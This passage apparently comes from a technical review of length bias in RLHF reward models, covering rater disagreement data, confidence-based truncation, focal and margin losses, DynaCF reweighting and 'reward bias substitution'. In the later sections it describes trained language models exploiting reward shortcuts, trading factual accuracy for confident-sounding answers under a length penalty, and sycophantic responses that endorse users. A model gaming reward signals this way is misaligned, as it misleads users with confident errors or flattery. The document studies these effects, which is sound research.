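*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) studied two datasets with several raters per comparison. MultiPref has about 10,000 comparisons. Four raters judged each one, choosing between a tie, a slight preference and a significant preference. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 comparisons, and three to five raters scored each response from 1 to 5 for helpfulness. The researchers treated a one-point difference as a slight preference and anything larger as a significant one.

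Preferences counted as diverging if raters disagreed about which response was better, unless every rater had chosen a tie or only a slight preference. By this definition, preferences diverged on 39% of MultiPref comparisons and 24% of HelpSteer2 comparisons. The definition excludes comparisons where every rater saw little difference, which is where raters would have the most reason to judge by length.

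Zhang and colleagues then read samples of the diverging comparisons and sorted them by the cause of disagreement. A comparison could be listed under several causes. The table omits disagreements about refusals and safety.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Verbosity | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Underspecified prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
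| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |
| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |

In one disagreement over verbosity, a user asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift. One response listed factors to consider in 356 words, and the other said in 53 words that it depends on the person.

These figures show that raters disagree about length, but not whether the longer or shorter response usually wins. A rater who wants a short answer contributes to a verbosity dispute as much as one who wants a long answer, so length agreement in these comparisons could be 50%. With at most 150 comparisons per dataset, the verbosity shares also have a margin of error of at least 8 percentage points.

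The researchers also did not sort the comparisons on which raters agreed, so there is no baseline. Raters' written justifications provide a rough one. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports that words about verbosity appear in 46.5% of the justifications in an earlier dataset, HelpSteer2-Preference, and 31.2% of those in its larger successor. Raters mostly agreed on the comparisons in both datasets. Counting words differs from reading for causes, but length seems to come up often whether or not raters agree.

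Some disagreement probably reflects indecision rather than differences in taste. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025), which studied how raters read, found more disagreement among those who went back and forth between the two responses at least twice. Raters also disagree with their own earlier choices. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten raters judged 75 comparisons again after three days. They chose the same response in 34 of the 46 cases where they had originally called it much better, and in 17 of the 29 where they had called it slightly better. Weak preferences may be noisier, but with so few judgements the gap could easily be due to chance.

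### How reward models score disputed comparisons

Zhang and colleagues trained reward models from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, some on the majority label for each comparison and others on every rater's individual judgement. On held-out comparisons, they recorded the probability that each model gave to the response it scored higher.

| How the raters judged | MultiPref, majority labels | MultiPref, all judgements | HelpSteer2, majority labels | HelpSteer2, all judgements |
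|---|---|---|---|---|
| No one opposed the majority's choice | 0.786 | 0.669 | 0.751 | 0.718 |
| Most called it a tie | 0.663 | 0.580 | 0.673 | 0.631 |
| Preferences diverged | 0.798 | 0.663 | 0.722 | 0.678 |
| Significant preferences in both directions | 0.820 | 0.690 | 0.731 | 0.694 |

The reward models were less decisive about ties, but about as decisive when raters disagreed as when they agreed. Training on every judgement lowered the probabilities overall without separating comparisons with disagreement from those with agreement. Most low-agreement comparisons are therefore not ambiguous to the reward model, if ambiguous means a reward difference near zero. They resemble the invented wedding toast example, where raters split 3–2 but the model firmly preferred one response.

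The researchers also tested whether small reward differences could identify disputes. They paired high-agreement comparisons with ones where preferences diverged significantly, and measured how often the diverging comparison had the smaller reward difference. This happened 44% to 49% of the time with their own single-score reward models, slightly worse than chance, and 40% of the time with Nemotron, a 70-billion-parameter reward model. Developers who discard comparisons with small reward differences will therefore keep most of the disputes. Models trained to predict a spread of scores for each response did better, reaching 65% at best.

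Length could explain some of this confidence. If disagreements about verbosity usually involve responses of very different lengths, a reward model that relies on length will score the two responses far apart, regardless of how the raters split. But Zhang and colleagues did not report length gaps or length correlations, and other features could have the same effect. An easy first check would be to compare the reward differences for disputes with large length gaps to those for disputes with small ones.

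### Length agreement and rater agreement

No study of MultiPref, HelpSteer2-Preference or HelpSteer3-Preference seems to report how often raters preferred the longer response separately for comparisons with high and low rater agreement, or for strong and slight preferences. *BA-DPO* (Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi, 2026) gives the closest figure, an overall one for MultiPref. Excluding ties, when one response had at least 1.5 times as many words as the other, the longer one won about 73% of the time (log-odds of 0.99). This is higher than the 55.7% to 63.1% in the three datasets from 2023, but those figures include comparisons with small length gaps.

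Even if the missing breakdown were available, it would be easy to misread. Suppose four raters judge every comparison, and each independently chooses the longer response 73% of the time, ignoring everything else. Sorting the comparisons by vote would then make them look different, even though they are all alike.

| Vote | Share of comparisons | Length agreement of the majority label |
|---|---|---|
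| 4–0 | 29% | 98% |
| 3–1 | 48% | 88% |
| 2–2 | 23% | 50%, if a coin toss decides |

The slope arises because the same votes determine both the group and the label. Researchers could avoid this by grouping comparisons by three raters' votes and taking the label from the fourth rater's vote. In this example, length agreement would then be 73% in every group, so any slope in real data would reflect an actual difference between comparisons.

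Ferrara and colleagues also examined whether raters share a preference for length. In their model, each rater $k$ has a personal length preference $\theta_k$. The probability that the rater chooses a long response over a short one is

$$\sigma(r_{\text{long}} - r_{\text{short}} + \theta_k),$$

where the rewards $r$ are common to all raters. Adding a constant to the reward of every long response and subtracting it from every $\theta_k$ leaves all the predictions unchanged. Votes can therefore reveal that one rater likes length more than another, but not whether the preference they have in common is a bias or a reasonable judgement of quality.

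The experiments used DPO, which does not train a separate reward model. Training on MultiPref made answers 96 tokens longer for a model with 0.5 billion parameters and 68 tokens longer for one with 8 billion. Ferrara and colleagues then tried Group-DRO, treating each rater as a group and giving more weight to raters the model fit poorly, but answers stayed as long as before. They attribute this to a length preference that all the raters share, which reweighting the raters cannot remove.

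If they are right, the preference should be most visible where raters agree. But Group-DRO reweights raters, not low-agreement comparisons, so a disputed comparison could keep its influence throughout training. The result is therefore only indirect evidence.

Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) kept such comparisons out of training in *HelpSteer2-Preference*. Three to five raters scored each comparison from −3 (the first response is much better) to 3 (the second is much better). The scale had no zero, so raters couldn't declare a tie. The researchers kept the three closest scores for each comparison and dropped the 10% of comparisons where those scores spanned more than two points. They also dropped the 22% whose average rounded to zero.

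Together, these rules remove every comparison in which the three scores have opposite signs. Scores with opposite signs that span no more than two points can only be −1 and 1, and any mixture of three such scores has an average that rounds to zero. In the comparisons that remain, a fourth or fifth rater may still have disagreed with the other three. The filters raised weighted Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of rater agreement on which 1 is perfect, from 0.489 to 0.878.

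HelpSteer3-Preference follows the same rules, so a reward model trained on either dataset cannot have learned to prefer length from a split among the retained scores. If its scores still correlate strongly with length, the cause must be the comparisons on which raters agreed or the language model it started from. The two papers' main experiments measure accuracy on benchmarks, which doesn't show whether either is the cause. Wang, Zeng and colleagues released all 40,476 of their comparisons, including those that average zero, so other researchers could train reward models with and without the latter.

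### Training on ties

Some developers keep ties as a separate kind of training data. In *Quark Medical Alignment*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe reward models for a medical question-answering system at Alibaba. Experts found no significant difference in correctness in up to half of the comparisons. The researchers argue that discarding ties, the usual practice, wastes data and makes the model worse at fine distinctions. The comparisons left after ties are discarded have a clear winner on correctness, though they may still be hard for the reward model.

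They add a term to the loss for each tied pair, weighted by a constant:

$$-\log \sigma\bigl(|r_1 - r_2|\bigr).$$

Minimizing this loss pushes the rewards of tied responses apart, because the loss is 0.69 when the rewards are equal and 0.13 when they differ by 2. The formula appears to be meant to keep them close together, so a minus sign is probably missing before the absolute value.

The sign would matter a lot for length. The table adds 1,000 ties to the worked example. Each tie is between responses of different lengths and has the same weight as an ordinary comparison.

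| Treatment of the ties | Fitted length weight | Predicted chance that the longer response wins |
|---|---|---|
| Discard them | 0.39 | 59.6% |
| Count each response as the winner half the time | 0.19 | 54.8% |
| Use the loss as printed | 1.37 | 79.8% |
| Use the loss with the missing minus sign | 0 | 50.0% |

With the minus sign, 192 ties would be enough to bring the length weight to zero, because the pull towards equal rewards doesn't weaken as the rewards get closer. This could overcorrect, because the experts compared correctness, and a patient might still have good reason to prefer the fuller of two correct answers.

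Xu and colleagues report that their method raised accuracy on medical correctness by 1% to 2%. They don't report its effect on length, so we can't tell from the experiment whether ties limit a length preference in a real reward model. Ties like those Moya and colleagues constructed, which differ only in irrelevant features, would test this more cleanly than pairs that experts found equally correct.

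### How to measure the contribution of low-agreement comparisons

No published study appears to measure how much of a reward model's length preference comes from low-agreement comparisons. MultiPref would allow a rough estimate without training a model. In the length-only model, a group of $n$ comparisons with length agreement $p$ gives the length weight an initial push proportional to $n(p - 0.5)$. Diverging preferences make up 39% of MultiPref, so they would supply 39% of the push if length agreement were the same everywhere. If length agreement were 55% for diverging preferences and 70% for the rest (invented figures), diverging preferences would supply only 14%.

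A proper test requires retraining. Three raters' votes would sort the comparisons and the fourth rater would supply the labels, as above. Researchers would then train three reward models on the same responses, changing only the labels of the low-agreement group:

- The first model gets the original labels.
- The second gets random labels with the same length agreement as the originals.
- The third gets coin tosses, which bring length agreement to 50%.

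If the length correlation is higher in the second model than in the third, the difference would show how much the tilt towards length in these labels contributes. A difference between the first and second models would show the effect of everything else in the labels, including information about quality that might reduce the model's reliance on length. Repeating the procedure on an equally large high-agreement group with similar length gaps would show which group matters more. The researchers should also test the models on responses padded with text that adds no information.

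A separate experiment could check whether raters favor the longer response when they see little difference in quality. Two panels would judge the same comparisons, but only one could declare ties. Where that panel mostly declares ties, the other panel's choices would show how often people pick the longer response when they have to choose.

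## Dropping or down-weighting easy comparisons

If easy comparisons teach reward models to prefer length, dropping or down-weighting them should weaken that preference. In the worked example, dropping the 200 easy comparisons lowered the length weight from 0.39 to 0.08. Several groups have tried something similar on real reward models, though none appears to have removed only the easy comparisons and reported the length correlation.

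### Retraining on half the data

Singhal and colleagues suspected that a set of easy comparisons was corrupting the training data. To test this, they measured an ordinary reward model's confidence on every training comparison, then trained a new reward model on about half of the data, chosen by confidence. They call this method confidence-based truncation.

It takes some work to establish which half they kept. The printed rule keeps a comparison if its confidence $\bar c$ satisfies

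$$\bar c < \theta_1 \quad\text{and}\quad \bar c > \theta_2, \qquad \text{with } \theta_1 < \theta_2.$$

No number is both below the lower threshold and above the higher one, so this rule selects nothing. The text describes training on low-confidence examples, and in 2023 Singhal and colleagues described the same selection as a central subset of the data. The thresholds are therefore probably reversed, which would mean the new models were trained on comparisons with reward differences near zero.

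The table compares truncation with ordinary training and with two other changes to the data, length balancing and random pairing.

| Training data | WebGPT: accuracy | WebGPT: length correlation | Stack: accuracy | Stack: length correlation | RLCD: accuracy | RLCD: length correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of it | 61.5% | 0.72 | 70% | 0.55 | 80% | 0.67 |
| Central half by confidence | 58.8% | 0.67 | 59.5% | 0.31 | 77.2% | 0.57 |
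| Balanced by length | 52.6% | −0.13 | 61.9% | −0.09 | 73.1% | 0.62 |
| Random pairs added | 62.5% | 0.35 | 72.6% | 0.37 | 80% | 0.43 |

Truncation lowered the length correlation on all three datasets, but only slightly on WebGPT, where the bias was strongest. The largest drop was on Stack, where accuracy also fell by 10.5 points. The truncated Stack model was no more accurate than always picking the longer response, which would be right about 59.6% of the time. It relied less on length than the ordinary model but had also lost most of that model's ability to judge quality.

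Truncation is a weak test of the hypothesis about easy comparisons because it removes both ends of the map. Along with the easy comparisons, it drops the confidently misranked ones, which the shorter response usually won and which therefore counteract a preference for length. In the invented WebGPT figures used earlier, 10% of comparisons are at the upper end, with a length agreement of 90%, and 5% are at the lower end, with a length agreement of 10%. Dropping both groups would lower overall length agreement only from 55.7% to 54.4%, whereas dropping the upper group alone would lower it to 51.9%. Truncation should therefore change length correlation on WebGPT only slightly, even if easy comparisons were the main cause of the bias.

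The experiment also needs a control trained on a random half of the data, which neither version of the paper reports. (The random baseline in the results gives the accuracy and correlation of guessing.) Truncation left about 50,000 of Stack's 100,000 comparisons, so some of the lost accuracy could come from having less data. In the 2020 experiments, training on a random third of WinoGrande lowered accuracy by 6.4 points. Without the control, we can't tell how much of the change in either measure depends on which comparisons the researchers removed.

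### Maps after removing the center or the top

In the appendix, Singhal and colleagues show data maps for two other subsets of RLCD. For the first, they trained on everything except the central section. The map kept its shape, which they take as a sign that the comparisons outside the center inherently tend to make the model learn the length correlation. For the second, they removed the upper section, which contains the easy comparisons. The new map was more tightly clustered around zero, with low variability, and looked more like WebGPT's. They suggest that removing the easy comparisons made the remaining patterns harder to learn and the model more brittle.

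The second selection is close to the missing test, but a map plots variability against confidence and does not show length, and the paper gives no length correlation for either model.

This cut would probably shrink reward differences, whatever it did to the length preference. Suppose the original model misranked 20% of the training comparisons, in line with its accuracy on held-out data. Removing the half it ranked best would raise the misranked share to 40%, leaving the new model with much less consistent evidence for anything the original had learned. The longer response would also win more often in the removed half than in the full dataset. RLCD's overall length agreement is 63.1%, so if it exceeded 76.2% in the removed half, the remaining labels would favor the shorter response.

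In 2023, Singhal and colleagues reported that truncation strategies other than keeping the center made no notable difference. If those strategies included removing only the upper section, this result counts against the idea that easy comparisons cause most of the bias. But they don't list the strategies or give figures for them.

### Balancing lengths and adding random pairs

Length balancing does not use confidence to decide which comparisons to drop. The researchers grouped comparisons by the difference in length between the two responses, in steps of 10 tokens. If, for example, the preferred response was 20 tokens longer more often than it was 20 tokens shorter, they randomly discarded comparisons from the larger group until the two counts matched.

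Equalizing the numbers of longer and shorter winners requires discarding at least 11% of WebGPT, 19% of Stack and 26% of RLCD, since longer winners outnumber shorter ones by $2p - 1$ of the total in a dataset with length agreement $p$. On Stack, balancing beat truncation on both measures, with a correlation near zero and higher accuracy. This suggests that the imbalance in Stack's labels caused most of its length bias, regardless of where on the map it lies. The WebGPT result is less informative because a model with 52.6% accuracy has learned very little. On RLCD, the correlation was still 0.62 after balancing.

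Random pairing adds comparisons instead of removing them. The researchers took a prompt with its rejected response, relabeled that response as preferred, and paired it with a response that had been preferred for a different prompt, so that a mediocre answer to the prompt ranks above a good answer to another one. Adding 25% more data this way lowered the length correlation on all three datasets without lowering accuracy on any, and adding 50% gave similar results.

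In the appendix map for WebGPT, the added comparisons form a separate group in the high-confidence zone, which means they were easy for the model. Adding these easy comparisons reduced the length correlation from 0.72 to 0.35, much more than truncation did. This is good evidence that a comparison doesn't lead the model to prefer length just because it is easy. These comparisons are easy because only one response answers the question, and length doesn't help to identify it.

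In the added comparisons, the longer response may even lose slightly more often than it wins, because the winners are responses that originally lost. In the worked example, adding 250 comparisons would lower the length weight from 0.39 to 0.31 if the longer response won half of them, and to 0.23 if it won only 40.4%, the reverse of the original 59.6%. The rest of the effect presumably comes from the reward model learning to judge relevance, which the length-only model can't do.

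### Output lengths after reinforcement learning

Singhal and colleagues then used these reward models to train language models with reinforcement learning. The table gives their average answer length in tokens. Training included a KL penalty, which discourages the model from moving away from the starting language model. One row shows the ordinary reward model with that penalty tripled.

| Reward model | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
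|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting language model) | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Ordinary | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Ordinary, with three times the KL penalty | 120 | 250 | 97 |
| Trained on the central half | 141 | 244 | 97 |
| Trained on length-balanced data | – | 148 | 82 |
| Trained with random pairs added | 139 | 256 | 112 |

On WebGPT, truncation cut the average answer from 230 tokens to 141, but probably not by weakening the reward model's preference for length, since its length correlation was still 0.67. Truncation may instead have shortened answers by making the reward differences smaller. *Reward Bias Substitution* points out that multiplying all rewards by a constant has the same effect as dividing the KL penalty by it, so a reward model with smaller differences leaves the language model closer to its starting point. The row with the larger KL penalty supports this explanation, because its answers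 are about as long as those from truncation on all three datasets, even though it uses the ordinary reward model.

In the RLCD results, length correlation predicts output length poorly. Random pairing gave the longest answers despite having the lowest correlation, 0.43, while balancing gave the shortest answers with a correlation of 0.62. Length correlation doesn't measure how much reward an extra paragraph earns. On Stack, most of the average answer lengths are close to the 256-token limit, so only large differences would show.

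The shorter answers from truncation weren't better than answers from ordinary RLHF, according to a panel of 12 simulated annotators built on OpenAI models. They won 44% of the time on WebGPT and Stack, close to the 42% for the starting language models, and 50% on RLCD. Answers from balancing won 57% of the time on Stack and those from random pairing 58%, but each won only 44% on RLCD. The researchers acknowledge that the panel may prefer longer answers, which would penalize truncation on WebGPT.

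### Reducing the weight of easy comparisons in the loss

Dropping comparisons requires a decision before training about which ones are easy. A loss function can instead reduce their weight as the model learns to fit them. The *InternLM2 Technical Report* (2024), on a family of open language models, describes one such function, called focal ranking loss. Write $P = \sigma(\text{reward difference})$ for the probability that the model gives to the preferred response. The loss for one comparison is

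$$-\Bigl(1 - 2\max\bigl(0,\, P - \tfrac12\bigr)\Bigr)^{\gamma} \log P.$$

When the model misranks a comparison, $P$ is below one half and the factor in front is 1, so the loss is the usual one. When the model ranks a comparison correctly, the factor falls from 1 towards 0 as the model becomes more confident, at a rate set by $\gamma$.

The next table compares this loss with the ordinary one, using $\gamma = 2$ as an example. The gradient weights account for the fact that the factor also changes with the reward difference.

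| Reward difference | −3 | −1 | 0.5 | 1 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factor in front of the logarithm | 1 | 1 | 0.57 | 0.29 | 0.009 |
| Gradient weight, ordinary loss | 0.95 | 0.73 | 0.38 | 0.27 | 0.047 |
| Gradient weight, focal ranking loss | 0.95 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.21 | 0.0013 |

A hard comparison with a reward difference of −1 has about 15 times the weight of an easy one with a difference of 3 under the ordinary loss, and about 580 times under the focal loss. Under the focal loss, easy comparisons therefore have almost no influence on training once the model has fitted them. They still have full influence at the start, when they supplied most of the net push in the worked example.

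The table also shows that the focal loss pushes harder than the ordinary loss at a reward difference of 0.5. This is because raising a small positive difference lowers the focal loss twice, once through the logarithm and once through the factor. The focal loss therefore discourages reward differences near zero. Even if raters choose at random, its average is 0.69 when the two rewards are equal and 0.62 when they differ by 0.44 in either direction.

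The focal loss could strengthen a weak preference for length. In the length-only model, it would raise the length weight from 0.39 to 0.62 if the model starts with a slight preference for longer responses. The loss has another, shallower minimum where the model prefers shorter responses. If the model trained on the easy comparisons alone, where length agreement is 90%, the focal loss would instead lower the weight from 2.20 to 1.39. The length-only model can't represent the intended benefit, because it gives all longer winners the same reward difference, so it can't separate the easy ones from the rest. Still, the calculation shows that down-weighting comparisons the model fits doesn't necessarily reduce a bias.

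The focal loss is intended to correct an imbalance between easy and difficult samples, not to reduce a preference for length. In *Skywork-Reward*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024) compared several loss functions, including focal ones, and concluded that the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss consistently worked best. They evaluated their reward models on RewardBench, which measures accuracy, so their results don't show which loss led to the weakest preference for length.

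The Skywork researchers also dropped a group of easy comparisons. One of their sources, WildGuardMix, pairs refusals with compliant answers. The refusal is preferred if the prompt is harmful, and the compliant answer if it is harmless. An early version of their reward model already ranked most pairs with ordinary prompts correctly, so they expected little benefit from training on them. They kept only pairs with adversarial prompts, which disguise harmful requests or make harmless ones look suspicious. Dropping the ordinary pairs could change the length preference in either direction, because the shorter response is usually preferred on harmful prompts and the longer one on harmless prompts.

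They did address length elsewhere by including 8,504 comparisons from OffsetBias, a dataset in which the rejected responses look well-formed but contain specific errors. The finished models still showed a large style bias in later tests. On RM-Bench, the 8-billion-parameter Skywork model scored 89.0% on the Easy split but only 46.6% on the Hard split, where the incorrect response has the more elaborate style. The 27-billion-parameter model scored 78.0% on Easy and 54.9% on Hard.

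### Down-weighting comparisons that depend on surface features

Those RM-Bench scores come from the June 2026 paper on DynaCF by Liu and colleagues, a different group from the Skywork researchers. Their method doesn't treat easy comparisons as a problem in themselves. They argue that a long preferred response does no harm if the model would still prefer it without its superficial advantages.

To check this, they edit the preferred response and leave the prompt and rejected response alone. The edits follow fixed rules:

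- The length edit shortens redundant text, but only if the preferred response is much longer than the rejected one.
- Other edits remove formatting, repetition and filler, or replace confident and flattering phrases with neutral ones.
- For maths and code, the rules are more cautious, and every number must survive.

The researchers prepare the edited versions before training and discard any that share too few words with the original. A comparison with no valid edited version keeps its full weight.

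During training, the current model scores each edited version. Let $\Delta$ be the original reward difference and $\Delta_k$ the difference after edit $k$. With $K$ edited versions, the sensitivity of the comparison is

$$s = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} |\Delta - \Delta_k| \;+\; \mu \cdot \frac{\text{number of edits with } \Delta_k < 0}{K},$$

where $\mu$ is a penalty for edits that leave the rejected response ahead. The comparison's usual loss is then multiplied by

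$$\max(0.1,\; 1 - s).$$

Two invented comparisons show how this method differs from selecting by confidence. Both have a reward difference of 3, so they are equally easy. In the first, shortening the preferred response lowers the difference to 2.9, and removing the formatting instead lowers it to 2.8. The average shift is 0.15, so the comparison keeps 85% of its weight. In the second, the same edits lower the difference to 1.6 and 2.4, respectively. The average shift is 1, so the weight falls to the minimum of 10%. The method keeps most of the first comparison's weight, whereas truncation would discard both comparisons.

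The length edit applies only when the preferred response is the longer one, so the method can reduce a preference for length but has no equivalent edit for a preference for brevity. If the edit made the two responses equally long, the length-only model would assign them equal rewards, and its length weight would settle at 0.18 instead of 0.39.

The penalty for negative differences could work against this. As printed, it applies whenever the edited response scores below the rejected one, even if the original response did too. A misranked comparison can therefore lose weight when the edits change nothing. Misranked comparisons that the shorter response won do the most to correct a length bias, so reducing their weight would help preserve the bias.

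Liu and colleagues trained reward models on HelpSteer3-Preference, starting from two sizes of Qwen3, a 2025 language model. They used the ordinary loss for the first 5% of training, because the model has no stable shortcuts to detect that early. They then recalculated the comparison weights at every step. With the 4-billion-parameter model, they also tried calculating them only once.

| Training of the 4-billion-parameter model | RM-Bench Easy | RM-Bench Normal | RM-Bench Hard |
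|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss | 91.3% | 74.4% | 41.3% |
| Weights calculated once, before training | 88.7% | 72.1% | 38.5% |
| Weights calculated once, after the first 5% | 90.0% | 73.2% | 40.2% |
| Weights recalculated at every step | 91.1% | 78.2% | 50.0% |

Recalculating the weights added 8.7 points on the Hard split with almost no loss on the Easy split. With the 8-billion-parameter model, DynaCF raised the Hard score from 49.8% to 54.4% and kept the Easy score at about 90%. The reweighting of Skywork data described earlier gained more on Hard, 14.2 points, but lost 14.0 points on Easy. The two results are hard to compare directly because they come from different models and data.

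Weights calculated once did worse than no weights. This suggests that the set of comparisons a model ranks by shortcuts changes during training, which is a problem for any method that selects data in advance. But the result isn't direct evidence against truncation, because Singhal and colleagues took their confidence scores from a model that had trained for several epochs, while the fixed weights here came from a model that had barely started training.

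To compare down-weighting with dropping, the researchers varied the minimum weight a comparison could receive. As they raised it from a low value, scores rose at first and then declined. Sensitive comparisons therefore seem to contain useful information, and giving them a small weight works better than discarding them.

These results do not isolate length, because RM-Bench's elaborate responses differ from the plain ones in both detail and formatting, and either could account for the gain. The researchers report that editing several kinds of surface feature substantially shifted the ordinary model's rewards, and that the shifts were smaller after training with DynaCF. But this test uses the same kinds of edits as the training method, and the paper doesn't report a length correlation or the length of answers from a language model trained with these rewards. It also doesn't report how sensitivity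 relates to confidence, so we don't know whether the down-weighted comparisons were mostly easy.

A substantial style bias remained. The gap between Easy and Hard narrowed from 50.0 to 41.1 points with the smaller model, and from 40.5 to 36.0 with the larger one.

### Whether another bias takes the place of length

Weakening a preference for length doesn't guarantee a better reward model. Surface features tend to occur together, so a language model that can no longer earn reward by writing more may earn it another way. *Reward Bias Substitution* (May 2026) uses its title phrase for cases where correcting one bias shifts a different superficial feature and the true quality of responses doesn't improve. If quality falls without such a shift, the paper calls the result overcorrection.

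Its main experiment changed the reward during reinforcement learning instead of the reward model's training data. The researchers trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small language model, with a recent Skywork reward model and subtracted a length penalty of

$$\lambda \cdot \frac{\text{number of tokens}}{100}.$$

They used three values of $\lambda$, with four training runs for each. The table gives the results without a penalty and with the largest one.

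| Measure | $\lambda = 0$ | $\lambda = 8$ |
|---|---|---|
| Mean response length (tokens) | 204 | 170 |
| Mean confidence expressed in answers | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones (0.5 is chance) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA, a test of open-ended factual questions | 0.56 | 0.41 |

Without the penalty, reinforcement learning left confidence and factual accuracy at the starting model's level, so the penalty caused the decline. Neither accuracy on a multiple-choice test nor the model's tendency to give in to users changed by a statistically significant amount.

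The paper interprets this as optimization pressure moving from length to confidence, since reward models tend to favor confident answers. Part of it may have a simpler cause. Phrases that express doubt take up tokens, so a length penalty discourages them directly, regardless of how the reward model scores confidence. Shorter answers also give the model fewer tokens to work out a fact. Either way, the penalty would have looked successful in an evaluation that measured only length.

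Unlike a penalty, dropping or down-weighting easy comparisons changes what the reward model learns from its labels. The same problem could still arise if removing those comparisons also removed most of the evidence about quality. The new model would then have to rely on whatever features still predicted the labels, which could be tone or formatting.

Accuracy on a fixed benchmark can't rule this out. *Reward Bias Substitution* proves that a successful correction, a substitution and an overcorrection can all produce identical scores on a fixed set of responses, even if the evaluators know the true quality of each one. The proof keeps the reward model and the correction the same and varies only the language model that developers then train. That model determines which kinds of responses training will reach, and the fixed set may not include them. Liu and colleagues tested DynaCF on RewardBench,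 RewardBench 2 and RM-Bench, all of which *Reward Bias Substitution* lists as having this limitation. DynaCF improved ranking accuracy, including on safety comparisons, but these results don't show how a language model would behave after training with the new rewards.

Correlations between reward and length can also mislead when they are pooled across prompts. The researchers re-tested a published correction that adjusts a reward model's scores after training. Across all responses to AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions, the average size of the correlation for five reward models fell from 0.316 to 0.037. Within individual prompts, however, the four newer models ended with negative correlations, three of them larger in size than before the correction, so the pooled figure hid an overcorrection. The length correlations for truncation avoid this problem because Singhal and colleagues calculated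 them within each prompt.

To tell the outcomes apart, the paper recommends training a language model with both the original and the corrected rewards, or at least using each to select the best of several responses. Researchers should then measure correctness, length, confidence and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). One reason the paper gives for including sycophancy is that an overcorrection that favored short responses might also favor flattering ones. In 14,375 responses from eight models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong, those that endorsed the person's behavior were about 125 characters shorter than the others.

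The paper surveys 30 published corrections, and none reports all of these measurements. The truncation experiment comes closer than DynaCF, because Singhal and colleagues trained language models and had a panel compare the answers. On WebGPT and Stack, the panel preferred the answers from ordinary RLHF. The researchers measured no surface feature except length, so the truncated reward models may have lost information about quality or replaced some of their preference for length with another bias.

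## Loss margins that grow with preference strength

Several groups have given strong preferences more influence on the reward model, not less. When raters thought one response was much better than the other, these groups trained the model to separate the two scores more widely. The usual way is a loss margin $m$ that rises with preference strength:

$$-\log \sigma(\text{reward difference} - m).$$

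The margin was meant to make reward models more accurate, not to change their preference for length. If the comparisons with strong preferences are also the easy ones, though, a margin could strengthen the models' preference for length.

### How a margin changes what the model learns

Because a margin raises the gradient weight, strong preferences keep affecting training for longer. With a margin of 3, a comparison with a reward difference of 3 has a weight of 0.50 instead of 0.05. The model therefore keeps learning whatever the strong preferences have in common, which may include length.

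In the worked example, a margin of 1 on the easy comparisons raised the length weight from 0.39 to 0.56. The longer response won 90% of those comparisons, but the length weight would rise at much lower win rates too. With overall length agreement at 59.6%, a margin of 1 on a group of comparisons lowers the length weight only if the longer response wins less than about 46% of them. The margin therefore raises the length weight even when longer and shorter responses win equally often. Without the margin, such a group holds the length weight down, because the model misranks the comparisons that the shorter response wins, and training gives those more weight. The margin also gives more weight to the comparisons that the longer response wins, which weakens this effect.

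The ordinary loss always rewards a wider gap between two responses' scores, even when one response is only slightly better. To widen the gap between nearly equal responses, the model needs a feature that separates them, and length is often available. The argument for margins is that they give strong preferences more influence over which features the model uses, and make the gaps between nearly equal responses small by comparison. But a weak preference with a margin of zero has exactly the ordinary loss, so the model is still pushed to widen that gap.

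Both arguments hold in the version of the worked example that includes quality, where quality identifies the winner of every easy comparison. At the start of training, a margin of 1 increases the push on the quality weight from 100 to 146 and the push on the length weight from 96 to 133, so quality gains slightly more. But with the margin, the quality weight has to be 1 higher before the easy comparisons' support for length falls to the same level. The length weight falls to 0.25 when the quality weight reaches 2, rather than 1 without the margin. A model that can detect quality well will eventually reach that higher quality weight, while one that can't will be left with a stronger length preference.

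Some of the increase in the length weight is only a change of scale. In the length-only model, applying the same margin of 1 to all 1,000 comparisons would raise the weight from 0.39 to 0.70, because every reward difference has to grow. Length correlation doesn't change with scale, so it would be a better test of whether a real model relies more on length relative to other features.

### Llama 2's four steps

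The best-known margins come from *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on its second generation of open language models. Raters chose the better of two responses and rated how much better it was on a four-point scale. The researchers trained the helpfulness reward model with a set of small margins and with a set of larger ones, and tested both against the ordinary loss on held-out comparisons.

| | Significantly better | Better | Slightly better | Negligibly better or unsure | Average |
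|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small margins | 1 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 | |
| Large margins | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | |
| Accuracy, no margin | 79.1% | 66.9% | 59.8% | 54.5% | 62.5% |
| Accuracy, small margins | 80.4% | 67.3% | 60.4% | 55.0% | 63.0% |
| Accuracy, large margins | 80.7% | 67.5% | 60.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |

Without a margin, the model ranked strong preferences much more accurately than weak ones, although it still misranked a fifth of the strong ones. This difference supports one assumption behind the worry about length.

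The margins improved accuracy most on the comparisons where they were largest. Meta's researchers report that large margins hurt accuracy on similar responses, but it was only 0.2 points lower than without margins, which could easily be chance. They consider accuracy on clearly different responses the most important for improving the chat model.

These accuracies don't show what happened to the length preference. If the longer response wins more often among strong preferences, a model could gain accuracy on them and lose some on close comparisons by relying more on length. Getting better at recognizing quality could produce the same pattern. The comparison of margins doesn't include length correlations, output lengths, or separate accuracy for cases where the shorter response was better. In the worked example, a margin of 3 on the easy comparisons and none on the rest would raise the length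 weight to 0.83.

Margins also pushed reward scores towards the extremes and into two clusters, more so with the large margins. The researchers warn that reinforcement learning can be sensitive to such changes in the reward distribution. In their own training they standardized the rewards first, which removes a change in overall scale but would not merge the two clusters.

*Llama 2* reports that the responses raters compared grew from an average of 159 tokens in the first weekly batch to 259 in the fourteenth, while newer versions of the chat model supplied them. The reward models may have contributed, but raters also wrote more complex prompts over the same period, and there was no parallel series of models trained without margins for comparison. Strong preferences also became rarer because the newer models often produced two good responses, so a margin tied to the rating would have affected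 a shrinking share of the new data.

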